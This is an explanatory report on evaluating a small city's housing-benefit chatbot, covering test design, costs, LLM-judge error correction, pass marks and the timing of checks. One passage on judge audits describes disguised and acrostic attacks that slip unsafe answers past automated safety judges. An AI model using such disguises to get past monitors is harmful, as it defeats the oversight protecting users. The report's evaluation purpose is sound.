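This matters because IMDA recommends generating synthetic questions from a smaller set as a practical way to enlarge a test. Rewordings show whether the chatbot can handle bad spelling, but they shouldn't count as new topics. IMDA also suggests generating questions and expected answers from the application's own documents. That is quick, but if Eastmere's web page has last year's income limit, the expected answer will have it too, and the chatbot will pass. Aarhus labels each of its test questions as real or synthetic, which takes little effort and would let the officer report results for the two types separately.

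Asking the same question several times also creates a cluster. Repeats measure whether the chatbot is consistent, which New York's was not, but they don't test it on anything new. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one attempt in ten, three attempts catch the mistake only 27% of the time. The officer should turn off caching, which saves money by reusing stored answers, because repeating a stored answer doesn't test consistency.

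An average score can hide a weak topic. If 100 questions are split equally among five topics, each topic gets 20, and even if the tool passes all 20, its true failure rate on that topic could still be 14%. Eastmere should therefore ask extra questions on the topic where a wrong answer could harm a family most, and report that topic's results separately. Including the extra questions in the overall score would distort it unless the officer weighted each topic properly.

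### Shrinking a large benchmark

Some public tests have far more prompts than a small team needs. AI Verify Foundation lists tests in Moonshot that range from 25 prompts to 198,884, and the largest is a test for toxic language. If Eastmere's chatbot took five seconds per reply and answered one prompt at a time, the largest test would take more than eleven days.

The simplest remedy is a random sample. The margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size, so 1,600 prompts drawn from that list give about the same ±1.1 points as 1,600 from a list ten times as long. Taking the first 1,600 rows is risky because many benchmarks group their questions by subject.

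Researchers have tried to improve on random sampling by choosing questions carefully. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used the results of many earlier models to find questions that can stand in for others. If the same models tend to pass or fail a group of questions, one question can represent the group, weighted by the group's size. With 100 questions chosen this way, they estimated a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random questions would typically give an error of nearly four points.

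*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) later compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with less encouraging results. Drawing questions at random and fitting a simple statistical model to the results beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods worked best for models similar to those already tested, and accuracy fell sharply for models better than the earlier ones.

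Safety tests are harder to shrink than tests of knowledge. An error of two points hardly matters when one model scores 60% and another 70%, but it is as large as the failure rate itself when an application fails 2% of the time. A small sample can also miss rare failures entirely. If an application fails 5 questions out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 will miss all five 59% of the time. A subset chosen to reproduce the average score may do no better, because questions that nearly every earlier model passed look redundant and may be dropped, even though this application could get one of them dangerously wrong.

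These methods don't help with Eastmere's own questions, because no earlier models have answered them. The methods also save only model calls, which usually aren't a small deployer's biggest expense.

### What a test costs

A team can estimate the cost of a test by separating model calls from staff time:

Cost = N × R × (A + J) + W × (S + N × Q + N × R × V)

The first part is the bill for model calls, and the second is the cost of people's hours. The table gives Eastmere's value for each term. All the values are assumptions, including the prices of $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. A token is a word or part of a word, and Promptfoo uses 1.3 tokens per word as a rough guide.

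| Term | Meaning | Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of questions | 100 |
| R | Times the suite asks each question | 3 |
| A | Model cost of one answer (3,000 tokens read, 300 written) | $0.0135 |
| J | Cost of judging one answer (1,000 tokens read, 200 written) | $0.006 |
| W | Cost of one hour of staff time | $50 |
| S | Set-up time | 8 hours |
| Q | Time to write a question and check its correct answer | 10 minutes |
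| V | Time to read one answer | 1 minute |

The model calls for the 300 answers cost $5.85, less than half a percent of the total. Staff time costs about $1,483, for 8 hours of set-up, nearly 17 hours of writing questions and 5 hours of reading answers.

Staff time would cost more than model calls even at a much higher token price. A sample configuration in Promptfoo's documentation sets the price at $0.0001 per token, or $100 per million. That would raise the cost of model calls to $135, and staff time would still cost eleven times as much.

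Running the test again is far cheaper, because the adapter and the questions already exist. If staff read all 300 answers, a second run costs about $256. If they rely on the LLM judge and read only 60 answers themselves, it costs about $56, though the judge will make some mistakes.

More questions cost more mainly because somebody has to write them. Writing 299 questions takes almost 50 hours, or about $2,500, while the model calls to ask each one once cost less than $6. A tool that helped a housing officer turn old emails into checked questions would therefore save Eastmere more than a cheaper model would. Large public benchmarks are the exception because their questions are free. Sending all 198,884 toxicity prompts to Eastmere's chatbot would cost about $2,700 for the answers alone, and sending a random sample of 1,600 would cost about $22.

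Paying for a commercial service makes sense if it saves enough of these hours. Agent Security Index compared six commercial red-teaming platforms in November 2026 and found published prices for only one, Enkrypt AI, whose cheapest paid plan was $149 a month. That is about the cost of three hours of the officer's time. The officer would still have to find out the correct answers.

With about 30 hours in total, Eastmere could spend the first day on the connection and the three check questions, then try ten real questions. If the chatbot gets four of the ten wrong, the officer can start looking for the cause before writing the other ninety.

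## Scoring answers, setting a pass mark and finding the fault

Once the suite has collected the chatbot's answers, someone has to find the wrong ones. Eastmere's officer would need more than eight hours to read 500 answers at a minute each. A simple program can look for a fixed phrase, such as the correct income limit, but it would mark a correct answer wrong for saying "two thousand dollars" instead of "$2,000". IMDA considers such checks most suitable where the criteria are objective and easy to verify. For answers in ordinary prose, the usual alternative is an LLM judge.

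### How an LLM judge scores an answer

The judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer, a standard to compare the answer with, and instructions on how to decide. It returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, and usually a short reason. If the housing office has written an expected answer, the judge can use it to measure accuracy. Otherwise, the judge can compare the chatbot's answer with the passages the search step retrieved to measure grounding, which is whether those passages support the answer.

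A long answer can be partly right, so IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims. Suppose the chatbot tells a resident to bring a payslip and a tenancy agreement, and to report a change of income within 60 days. The two documents are correct but the deadline is 30 days, so the precision is two out of three. If the expected answer contains four facts, the completeness is two out of four. IMDA notes that a question-answering application may put precision first, because users can ask another question. That reasoning is weaker for housing benefit, since a resident who doesn't know about a third document won't ask about it.

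Judges can give different verdicts on the same answer, and some tend to give longer answers higher scores. A deployer therefore needs to check the judge before relying on its score.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

To check a judge, a person labels a set of answers as right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the labels with the verdicts. This gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of right answers it passes.

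The overall rate of agreement is a poor substitute for these. If 96% of a chatbot's answers are right, a judge that passes every answer will agree with people 96% of the time while catching none of the wrong ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use the two numbers to correct a judge's score, with a formula that statisticians first developed for imperfect screening tests. The judge's flags include real failures that it caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake:

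flagged rate = true failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − true failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose Eastmere's officer takes 500 questions from the chatbot's log, and the judge flags 40 of the answers, or 8%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, half the flagged rate.

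| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Answer is right | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Only 16 of the judge's 40 flags mark real failures. It wrongly flags just 5% of right answers, but right answers are so common that these false flags outnumber the real failures. It agrees with people on 472 of the 500 answers (94.4%), which is less often than a useless judge that passes everything.

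The 4% is also uncertain, because the officer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. If the labelled set had 50 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the method that Lee and colleagues recommend would give a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more right answers would narrow the interval most.

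Wrong answers are harder to collect. At a failure rate of 4%, the officer would have to read about 1,250 answers to find 50 wrong ones. The formula allows the labelled set to contain a larger share of failures than the test does, so the officer could save time by taking some wrong answers from an early, worse version of the chatbot. But this works only if the judge is equally good at spotting both versions' mistakes.

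*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. The study used two judges to compare two models on maths and biology questions. On biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using one model's labels to correct both scores could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing labels between them. Eastmere would therefore need to label some new answers after switching to another foundation model.

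### Reading the flags instead

A small team may not need the formula. Lee and colleagues compared a corrected judge with human labelling of a random sample, and found that the judge's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are wrong. At Eastmere's failure rate, human labelling does better. If the officer had read 150 random answers and found six wrong, the interval would run from about 2% to 8%, which is narrower than the judge's interval for the same number of labels.

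The judge is more useful for finding failures. Reading the 40 answers it flags takes 40 minutes and finds 16 wrong ones, while 40 random answers would contain one or two. The officer could then read 100 random answers from the 460 that the judge passed. If all 100 are right, probably no more than 14 of the 460 are wrong, which puts the total at between 16 and 30 of the 500. Reading both sets takes less than two and a half hours and doesn't require a separate labelled set.

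### How real judges perform

In two published audits, the judge flagged more safe answers than it missed unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of AI models that take spoken input, compared a judge's verdicts with people's on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.86. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 2 unsafe answers and raised 112 false alarms, so only 61% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

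More than a third of the answers in the *SARSteer* audit were unsafe. If the same judge checked Eastmere's 500 answers, it would flag about 85, but only 20 of those answers would actually be wrong. So a vendor's figure for how often its judge's flags are correct may be far too high for a chatbot that rarely fails.

The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) was too lenient. It missed 26 violations, mostly subtle ones, in a sample of 270 answers. The study reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is the number of misses divided by all 270 answers. Dividing by the number of violations instead gives about 13%. Readers should check which denominator a report uses, because the difference grows as violations become rarer.

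Answers to hostile tests are harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on answers to adversarial attacks, partly because the attacks distort the text. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the result probably overstates how badly judges do on a whole test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated judges on 35,508 answers to disguised questions in Chinese. No judge was best on every measure. When the disguise required the model to write an acrostic, in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message, the judges caught between 0.7% and 14% of the unsafe answers.

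Eastmere's chatbot mostly gives advice, which is hard to score for another reason. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers to about 350 questions. The models mostly agreed on whether answers about violence and crime were safe, but not on whether advice in regulated fields such as finance was. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an LLM shouldn't give it at all. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, apparently gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict.

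The study had no correct labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. Some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions, because the researchers asked whether a response was safe without specifying what the application was allowed to do. Eastmere can ask a narrower question, such as whether the answer gives the same income limit as the housing office's rules. Verdicts sometimes changed when the researchers translated or paraphrased an answer, so a city that serves residents in several languages should check its judge in each one.

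### Criteria that change during grading

The correction assumes that people know a wrong answer when they see one. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out what counts as wrong only while grading. Their tool, EvalGen, uses an LLM to suggest criteria, which the user can edit. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user gives sample answers a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

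Nine practitioners who used LLMs at work tried EvalGen on a task of extracting names from 100 tweets. As they graded, they thought of new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant who had picked criteria before grading anything said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

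The nine participants gave scores from 1 to 7, averaging 3.8, when asked whether the final checks matched their grades. The study was small and the task unfamiliar, and people who know their subject well may change their minds less. Still, a housing officer at Eastmere might change their mind in the same way, first failing every answer that doesn't list all the required papers, then deciding that a link to the list is good enough.

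Criteria drift seems to conflict with the rule that a deployer should fix the pass mark before testing, since a score means little if the definition of a wrong answer is still changing. The officer can avoid this problem by using two sets of answers. The two colleagues first grade 20 or 30 trial answers, argue about the borderline ones and write down what they decide. They then freeze the criteria and run the real test on new questions. If they change the criteria later, they need to grade the old answers again and recheck the judge.

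### Setting the pass mark

IMDA recommends different kinds of pass mark for different harms. For severe or irreversible harms, such as illegal content or dangerous replies about self-harm, it recommends a "hard gate", which means zero failures on the test. It acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

An LLM judge can't enforce a hard gate alone. Suppose Eastmere asks 50 questions in which a resident mentions suicide or abuse, and the chatbot handles every one properly. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would still wrongly flag two or three answers on average. If the chatbot did fail some questions, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss one failure in five on average. A person should read all 50 answers, which takes less than an hour.

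For less serious failures, IMDA suggests comparing the application with something else. The choice of comparison depends on the risk.

| Comparison | Where it would help Eastmere | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who do the same job | Benefit questions, by giving the same ones to housing staff | Staff can ask a caller for missing details, which a written test may not allow |
| The previous version | Any change to the instructions or documents | A bad chatbot can improve and still be bad |
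| The base model | Offensive content, since the application should be no worse | Local rules, which the base model doesn't know |
| Similar applications | Common attacks, if published scores exist | Scores from different questions aren't comparable |

If a deployer has nothing suitable to compare with, IMDA allows it to set the pass mark after a quick trial on part of the test.

Setting the pass mark before the full test stops people from changing it to suit the result. IMDA permits changes afterwards if the deployer documents the evidence for them. The mark might go up if the failures are worse than expected, or down if another safeguard limits the harm. A team in a hurry to launch can easily find reasons to lower it, so someone outside the team should approve the change.

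IMDA says no single baseline could suit every application. A medical chatbot needs more accuracy than one that handles general enquiries, and invented facts do little harm in an application that writes poems. But setting a baseline is hard for deployers with no experience to draw on, and a small team left to set its own may never do so. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed struggled to define what to measure or what counted as good, such as whether 40% was a good score.

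It makes sense for a tool to supply a pass mark when it also supplies the questions and the scoring method, because the mark then means the same thing for every user. Singapore's Litmus, for example, has a default of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. The same 95% would mean something different for Eastmere's own questions about benefits, where every failure might stop a family from applying. A toolmaker could still help by offering a starting figure and asking the deployer to name its hard gates and confirm or change the figure before the first run.

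The judge's mistakes also affect whether an application passes. Eastmere's raw score of 92% fails a mark of 95%, while its corrected score of 96% passes. Even a flawless chatbot would score about 95% with this judge and would fail nearly half the time. After reading the flags and the sample, the officer has 16 real failures to fix and knows that between 16 and 30 answers are wrong in total. A mark of 95% allows only 25 wrong answers, so the result is still unsettled.

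### Scores that nobody can act on

Many teams get stuck at this point, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Seventeen of their interviewees had collected results but had trouble using them to improve the product.

Some results were too vague to act on. A woman who tried one team's training chatbot found it patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies.

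Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause. An LLM application has many adjustable parts, including the wording of its instructions, the choice of model, and how the search step divides and ranks documents. A data scientist asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another interviewee said that a failure could come from a combination of six things, and that finding the cause required a whole new set of tests. A designer who worked on municipal services, probably the interviewee closest to Eastmere, said a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing what had caused it.

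Some teams had no plan for a bad score. One interviewee asked what would happen if the chatbot scored 0.5 for grounding, and the best answer was to monitor trends. Nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product. Another interviewee described colleagues who heard about problems late in development and launched anyway, and said that nobody ever invests in fixing known problems. Better diagnosis would not have helped that team, because it was unwilling to act.

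Van der Maden and colleagues propose three remedies, drawn from what more successful teams did and from earlier research.

The most ambitious option is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice that failure, and what it could adjust. One interviewee listed the outcomes the team wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements, and linked every test to a requirement, so the team could tell from a failed test which requirement the product had not met. Eastmere's chatbot already exists, but the officer could still write such a list in an afternoon.

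They also recommend recording what the team learns. Some teams held half-hour weekly meetings to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an answer was wrong rather than just mark it. One team reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation materials. At Eastmere, a housing officer who writes "this rule changed in April" next to a wrong answer has almost identified the fault.

The third remedy is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record the date, the result and whether the team kept the change. One interviewee's team often threw everything out and started again because it couldn't isolate problems. Changing one thing at a time is sensible, but it can miss a fault that takes two changes to fix. For example, a longer passage from the website might help only if the instructions also tell the model to read to the end.

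The evidence for these remedies is what interviewees said about their own teams. Nobody has compared teams that adopted them with teams that didn't.

### Testing the parts separately

Component tests can show which part of an application caused a failure. IMDA describes two ways to run them. A tester can run one part alone, or run the whole application with and without that part and compare the results.

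IMDA compares a retrieval-augmented generation system to a student in an open-book exam. A student who gets an answer wrong may have failed to find the right chapter, or may have found it and then misread or ignored it. These faults need different fixes, so the tester needs to know which passages the search step returned for each question. Eastmere's adapter has to save those passages separately from the answer, as the one in Aarhus does.

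Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers a question about whether students can claim housing benefit. The officer first reads the city's web page, because no change to the chatbot will help if the page is wrong. If the page is right, the officer checks whether the search step returned the relevant passage. If it did not, the officer can paste the passage into the prompt and ask again. A correct answer means retrieval was the problem. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the instructions or the model, and the officer can try rewording the instructions before paying for a different model.

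Suppose the officer does this for all 16 failures.

| What the officer finds | Failures | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The web page is out of date | 4 | Correct the page |
| The search step missed the right passage | 7 | Divide the pages differently, or search by both keyword and meaning |
| It returned the right passage among many irrelevant ones | 2 | Return fewer passages |
| It returned the right passage, but the answer contradicts it | 2 | Tell the model to rely only on the passages, then consider another model |
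| The model's reply was right, but a filter blocked it | 1 | Adjust the filter |

An overall score of 96% would have shown none of this. Eleven of the failures come from the documents or missing passages, so buying a better model would probably help little. Correcting the web page is the quickest fix, and it also helps residents who never use the chatbot.

With more questions, a team can score retrieval automatically. Someone records which passage should answer each question, and a program checks whether the search step returned it. Recall is the share of needed passages that the search returns, and precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant text. If recall is high but the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much irrelevant text.

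Grounding scores need more care because the four answers based on an out-of-date page would get perfect scores for accurately repeating it.

Component tests can also find faults behind correct answers. The chatbot might get a question right even though the search step returned the wrong page, perhaps because the model learned a national rule in training. It would then keep giving the old answer after the rule changed. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tests for a related weakness. It generates questions from a set of documents, removes the information needed to answer them, and checks whether the model declines to answer or answers anyway.

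Some deployers cannot look inside their application. A small firm whose billing software includes an AI assistant can still send the vendor a few failed conversations along with the correct answers, which is more useful to the vendor than a percentage score.

### A report that someone can act on

The head of housing, who must approve any decision to take the chatbot offline, has perhaps five minutes and has never heard the term "specificity".

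Practitioners disagree about how much a single number helps. One of van der Maden's interviewees chose the F1 score because it gave colleagues one figure, even if they didn't know how it worked. Another preferred examples, as did Holstein's translation manager. This interviewee found a judge that pointed out strong and weak passages more useful than one that gave scores. A report can give the number and then show some conversations.

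EvalGen's results table has a row for each answer and a column for each criterion, so readers can check the verdicts themselves. One participant said the table "earns trust". EvalGen also has a report card that gives the share of bad answers the checks caught and the share of good answers they failed. One of the nine participants needed these figures explained, although all were expert programmers. A housing manager would probably find a sentence such as "24 of the 40 warnings were false alarms" easier to understand.

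Eastmere's report could fit on one page.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Send all questions about students to the telephone line until the repair is finished |
| Result | Of 500 answers, at least 16 were wrong and probably no more than 30; the pass mark allows 25 |
| Who is affected | Seven of the 16 wrong answers were to students, mostly telling them that they could not claim when they could |
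| Examples | Three real conversations without names, each beside the correct rule |
| Cause | The search step misses the page on students, and another page is out of date |
| Repairs | The housing office corrects the page by Friday; the IT officer changes the search settings next week |
| How we checked | A judge screened all the answers, and a housing officer read its 40 flags and 100 of the answers it passed |
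| Not tested | Questions in other languages, and conversations of more than one message |

The decision comes first because a busy reader may stop there. Each repair has an owner and a date, which the interviewees' unresolved issues usually lacked.

No study described here has tested a report like this on people without technical training. Eastmere could run a small test by giving the page to the head of housing and asking what should happen next. If the answer is "keep an eye on it", the officer needs to rewrite the first row.

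## Timing, automation and default settings

Eastmere's officer has tested the chatbot once and begun the repairs, but could easily forget to repeat the test after later changes. A tool could repeat it automatically by default. Experience at Facebook and Google suggests that a check's timing and default setting may matter more than its quality.

That experience comes from tools for checking ordinary program code, so it is only an analogy for AI evaluation. Two small experiments are more relevant because they tested fairness warnings and tools on people building predictive models, although neither involved an LLM application.

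### The same analysis at two different times

A static analysis tool looks for faults in a program's code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Facebook's developers responded to one such tool, Infer.

At first, Infer ran every night over all the code of Facebook's Android app and listed the faults it found. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it. Developers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then made Infer comment during code review, when a colleague reads a developer's new code before it joins the main program. The analysis and its rate of false alarms were unchanged, but developers fixed more than 70% of the faults Infer reported there.

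Facebook's developers said that a report about old code forced them to drop their current problem and remember a different one, while at code review they were already thinking about the code in question. They also said that the nightly reports often went to the wrong people, since whoever caused a fault might have moved to other work or left the company. Infer's target was to finish within 15 to 20 minutes on average, because a comment that arrived an hour later could come too late for the discussion.

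This was not a controlled experiment. The first list was short, but chance can't explain a rise from almost nothing to 70%. A bigger problem is that the nightly list covered the whole app, including code that had been running for a long time, while the comments at review covered only new faults.

Old faults may be less important. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues surveyed Google developers about the same kinds of problem found at different stages (*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, 2018). The developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when a tool caught them during compilation, but only 21% when it found them in code already in use. Testing and review had probably already caught the serious ones. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore have come from reporting faults more worth fixing.

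A list can still be useful to people whose job is to read it. Facebook's security engineers worked through a similar list from Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security and privacy holes. Over six months, the list accounted for 122 severe problems and warnings at code review for 211, even though only about a third of Zoncolan's categories of check appeared at review. Eastmere has nobody whose job is to read such a list, so a weekly email listing failed questions would probably do no better than Infer's first list.

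### Google's limit on false alarms

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs, a free checker for Java programs, over all its code every night and putting the results on a dashboard, but few developers visited it. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed the most important ones as bug reports. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

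The team next moved the warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer, but this attempt also failed. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because developers had lost trust in the tool over warnings they thought pointless. Developers could also adjust which warnings they saw, so colleagues on the same project saw different problems. Good timing did not save a checker that people distrusted, which is evidence against the claim that timing matters more than quality.

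Google's later system, Tricorder, also showed warnings at code review but limited false alarms. Sadowski and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no useful action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that the developer didn't understand. Fewer than 10% of a check's warnings at code review may be effective false positives, and a check that stops the program from compiling must produce none. According to a footnote, the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies.

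Google enforces the limit with two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% for any check, the Tricorder team switches that check off until its makers improve it. In January 2018, "Please fix" got more than 5,000 clicks a day and "Not useful" got 250. These counts leave out people who ignore a warning without clicking either button, so the true share of ineffective warnings may be higher.

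Better wording sometimes solved the problem. One check warned about a function that accepts only one type of placeholder in its text. About once a week, a developer mistakenly reported that the warning was wrong. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the message to state the rule directly.

Eastmere's LLM judge would far exceed Google's limit, since 24 of its 40 flags were false alarms. To meet the limit while catching the same 16 failures, it could wrongly flag only one of the 480 right answers. An officer can tolerate more false alarms when setting aside an hour to read flags than when the judge interrupts every edit.

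### Why developers give up on a checker

Interviews with developers also suggest that timing is only part of the problem. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry.

| Subject | Developers who described something bad (of 20) | Developers who described something good |
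|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 | 10 |
| Adjusting the tool | 17 | 3 |
| Fitting it into their work | 15 | 7 |
| The output, including false alarms | 14 | 7 |
| Using it as a team | 9 | 7 |

Nineteen people said it was important for a tool to fit into the way they worked. One said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." But more of them had struggled to understand results than to fit the tool into their work. Many wanted the tool to suggest fixes as well as report faults.

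Developers disagreed about the best time for a warning. Some wanted the tool to run constantly in the background, while others preferred to see results when they compiled the program and had reached a stopping point. Many wanted to postpone a warning, but most tools only let them turn it off, and one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn it back on.

All 20 developers had used these tools before, so Johnson and colleagues could not learn why other developers never start using them. Three of the 20 used a tool partly because it came with their programming software. This is weak evidence in favour of defaults, because the study didn't compare them with developers who had to install a tool themselves.

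### Fairness warnings in a data scientist's notebook

*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on the timing of warnings during AI development. Retrograde is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in small steps. An orange marker appears if, for example, the data includes race or gender, or a model performs worse for one group. The user can open the marker for details or ignore it.

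The researchers hired 51 data scientists through two freelance and survey websites and paid each $80 for about two hours' work. They asked them to build a model that would approve or refuse loans with no human oversight. The researchers had created the data so that 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants got a loan. They randomly assigned 17 participants to see warnings throughout the task, 17 to see them all near the end, and 17 to see none.

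| Result | Warnings throughout | Warnings near the end | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to decide on loans | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code, which can stand in for race | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Deleted all rows with missing data | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Merged inconsistent labels, such as "black" and "Black" | 5 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
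| Average gap in F1 score between racial groups | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Would be uncomfortable putting the model into use | 65% | 76% | 47% |

The first row is the main evidence for showing warnings early. Participants who saw the warnings only near the end could still go back and remove race and gender, but most did not. One said they hadn't fully taken the warnings into account because "they only popped up at the end".

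Harrison and colleagues call this difference significant, but they did not compare the groups statistically because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for early warnings against none and about 0.08 for early against late. The evidence that early warnings work better than late ones is therefore suggestive but not firm.

The racial gap in F1 score is weaker evidence about timing, because both groups with warnings saw the report on racial differences at about the same stage. The median gap was 0.22 in both groups, smaller than in the group without warnings, so the report itself probably helped.

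Early warnings hardly changed the use of ZIP codes, so a model could drop race and still discriminate by neighbourhood. The gap between men and women was between 0.12 and 0.14 in all three groups. The researchers had also hoped that the warnings would make people clean their data more carefully in general, but those who saw early warnings merged inconsistent labels least often. One reason is that all the inconsistent labels were in the race column, which many people in that group had already removed.

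In the experiment, 34 participants had no warnings or only late ones. None of them did the calculations behind three of Retrograde's five types of warning on their own, although they had the data and the skills and were being paid for their time. Even capable people may never do a check that is optional and laborious.

Some participants found the warnings annoying or confusing, and many wanted clearer instructions about what to do next. In early trials, showing two types of warning together overwhelmed people, so the researchers delayed one of them. One participant who saw the early warnings knew that using race and gender was a problem but kept both because they made the model more accurate.

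### A short story and a toolkit

A later experiment, *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of drawing attention to fairness but did not study timing. The participants were 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience. Each built one model without help and another at least a day later. For the second model, six first read a short passage about unfair lending or a similar problem, and the other six used Aequitas, a free fairness toolkit that runs inside a notebook.

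The researchers watched for 12 responsible practices, such as examining subgroups or auditing a model for bias. Their fairness measure compares how often the model's positive predictions are wrong for a disadvantaged group and for other people. A value of 1 means they are wrong equally often for both.

| Measure | Before and after the story | Before and after Aequitas |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible practices, out of 12 | 2.8 → 5.7 | 3.7 → 8.1 |
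| Unfairness ratio, where 1 is equal | 2.05 → 1.65 (not significant) | 2.45 → 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 0.59 → 0.60 (not significant) | 0.61 → 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5 → 2.7 (not significant) | 1.7 → 3.0 |

Nobody audited their first model for bias. All six participants given Aequitas later did so, which is unsurprising because the researchers had told them to use an auditing tool. Using it also added a point to their score for responsible practices. Four of the six who read the story also audited their model, which is more interesting because nobody had given them a tool. The improvement in their models' fairness could have been due to chance.

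Everyone worked without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement in both groups. The results also don't show that fairness can improve without reducing accuracy, because Dong and colleagues calculate that with six people per group, they had only a 17% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on accuracy.

Aequitas checks a model after someone has built it. Retrograde's warnings seemed less effective at that stage, but the models checked with Aequitas still became much fairer. A late check can evidently work if people have to use it and still have time to make changes. One participant called Aequitas "a forcing function". An employer that only makes the toolkit available will probably see less improvement.

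### How strong defaults are

Neither experiment compared a check people could switch off with one they had to switch on. Most research on that question comes from other fields, such as consumer choices and environmental behaviour.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. On average, people were much more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research. If a safety test were switched on by default, an effect of this size would raise the share of deployers running it from 10% to about 27%, or from 50% to about 75%. The effects varied widely between studies, and a few defaults did not work.

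That average may be too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) corrected for this in a different and broader collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. After the correction, the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults. This result is a reason to doubt the size of the 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults fail.

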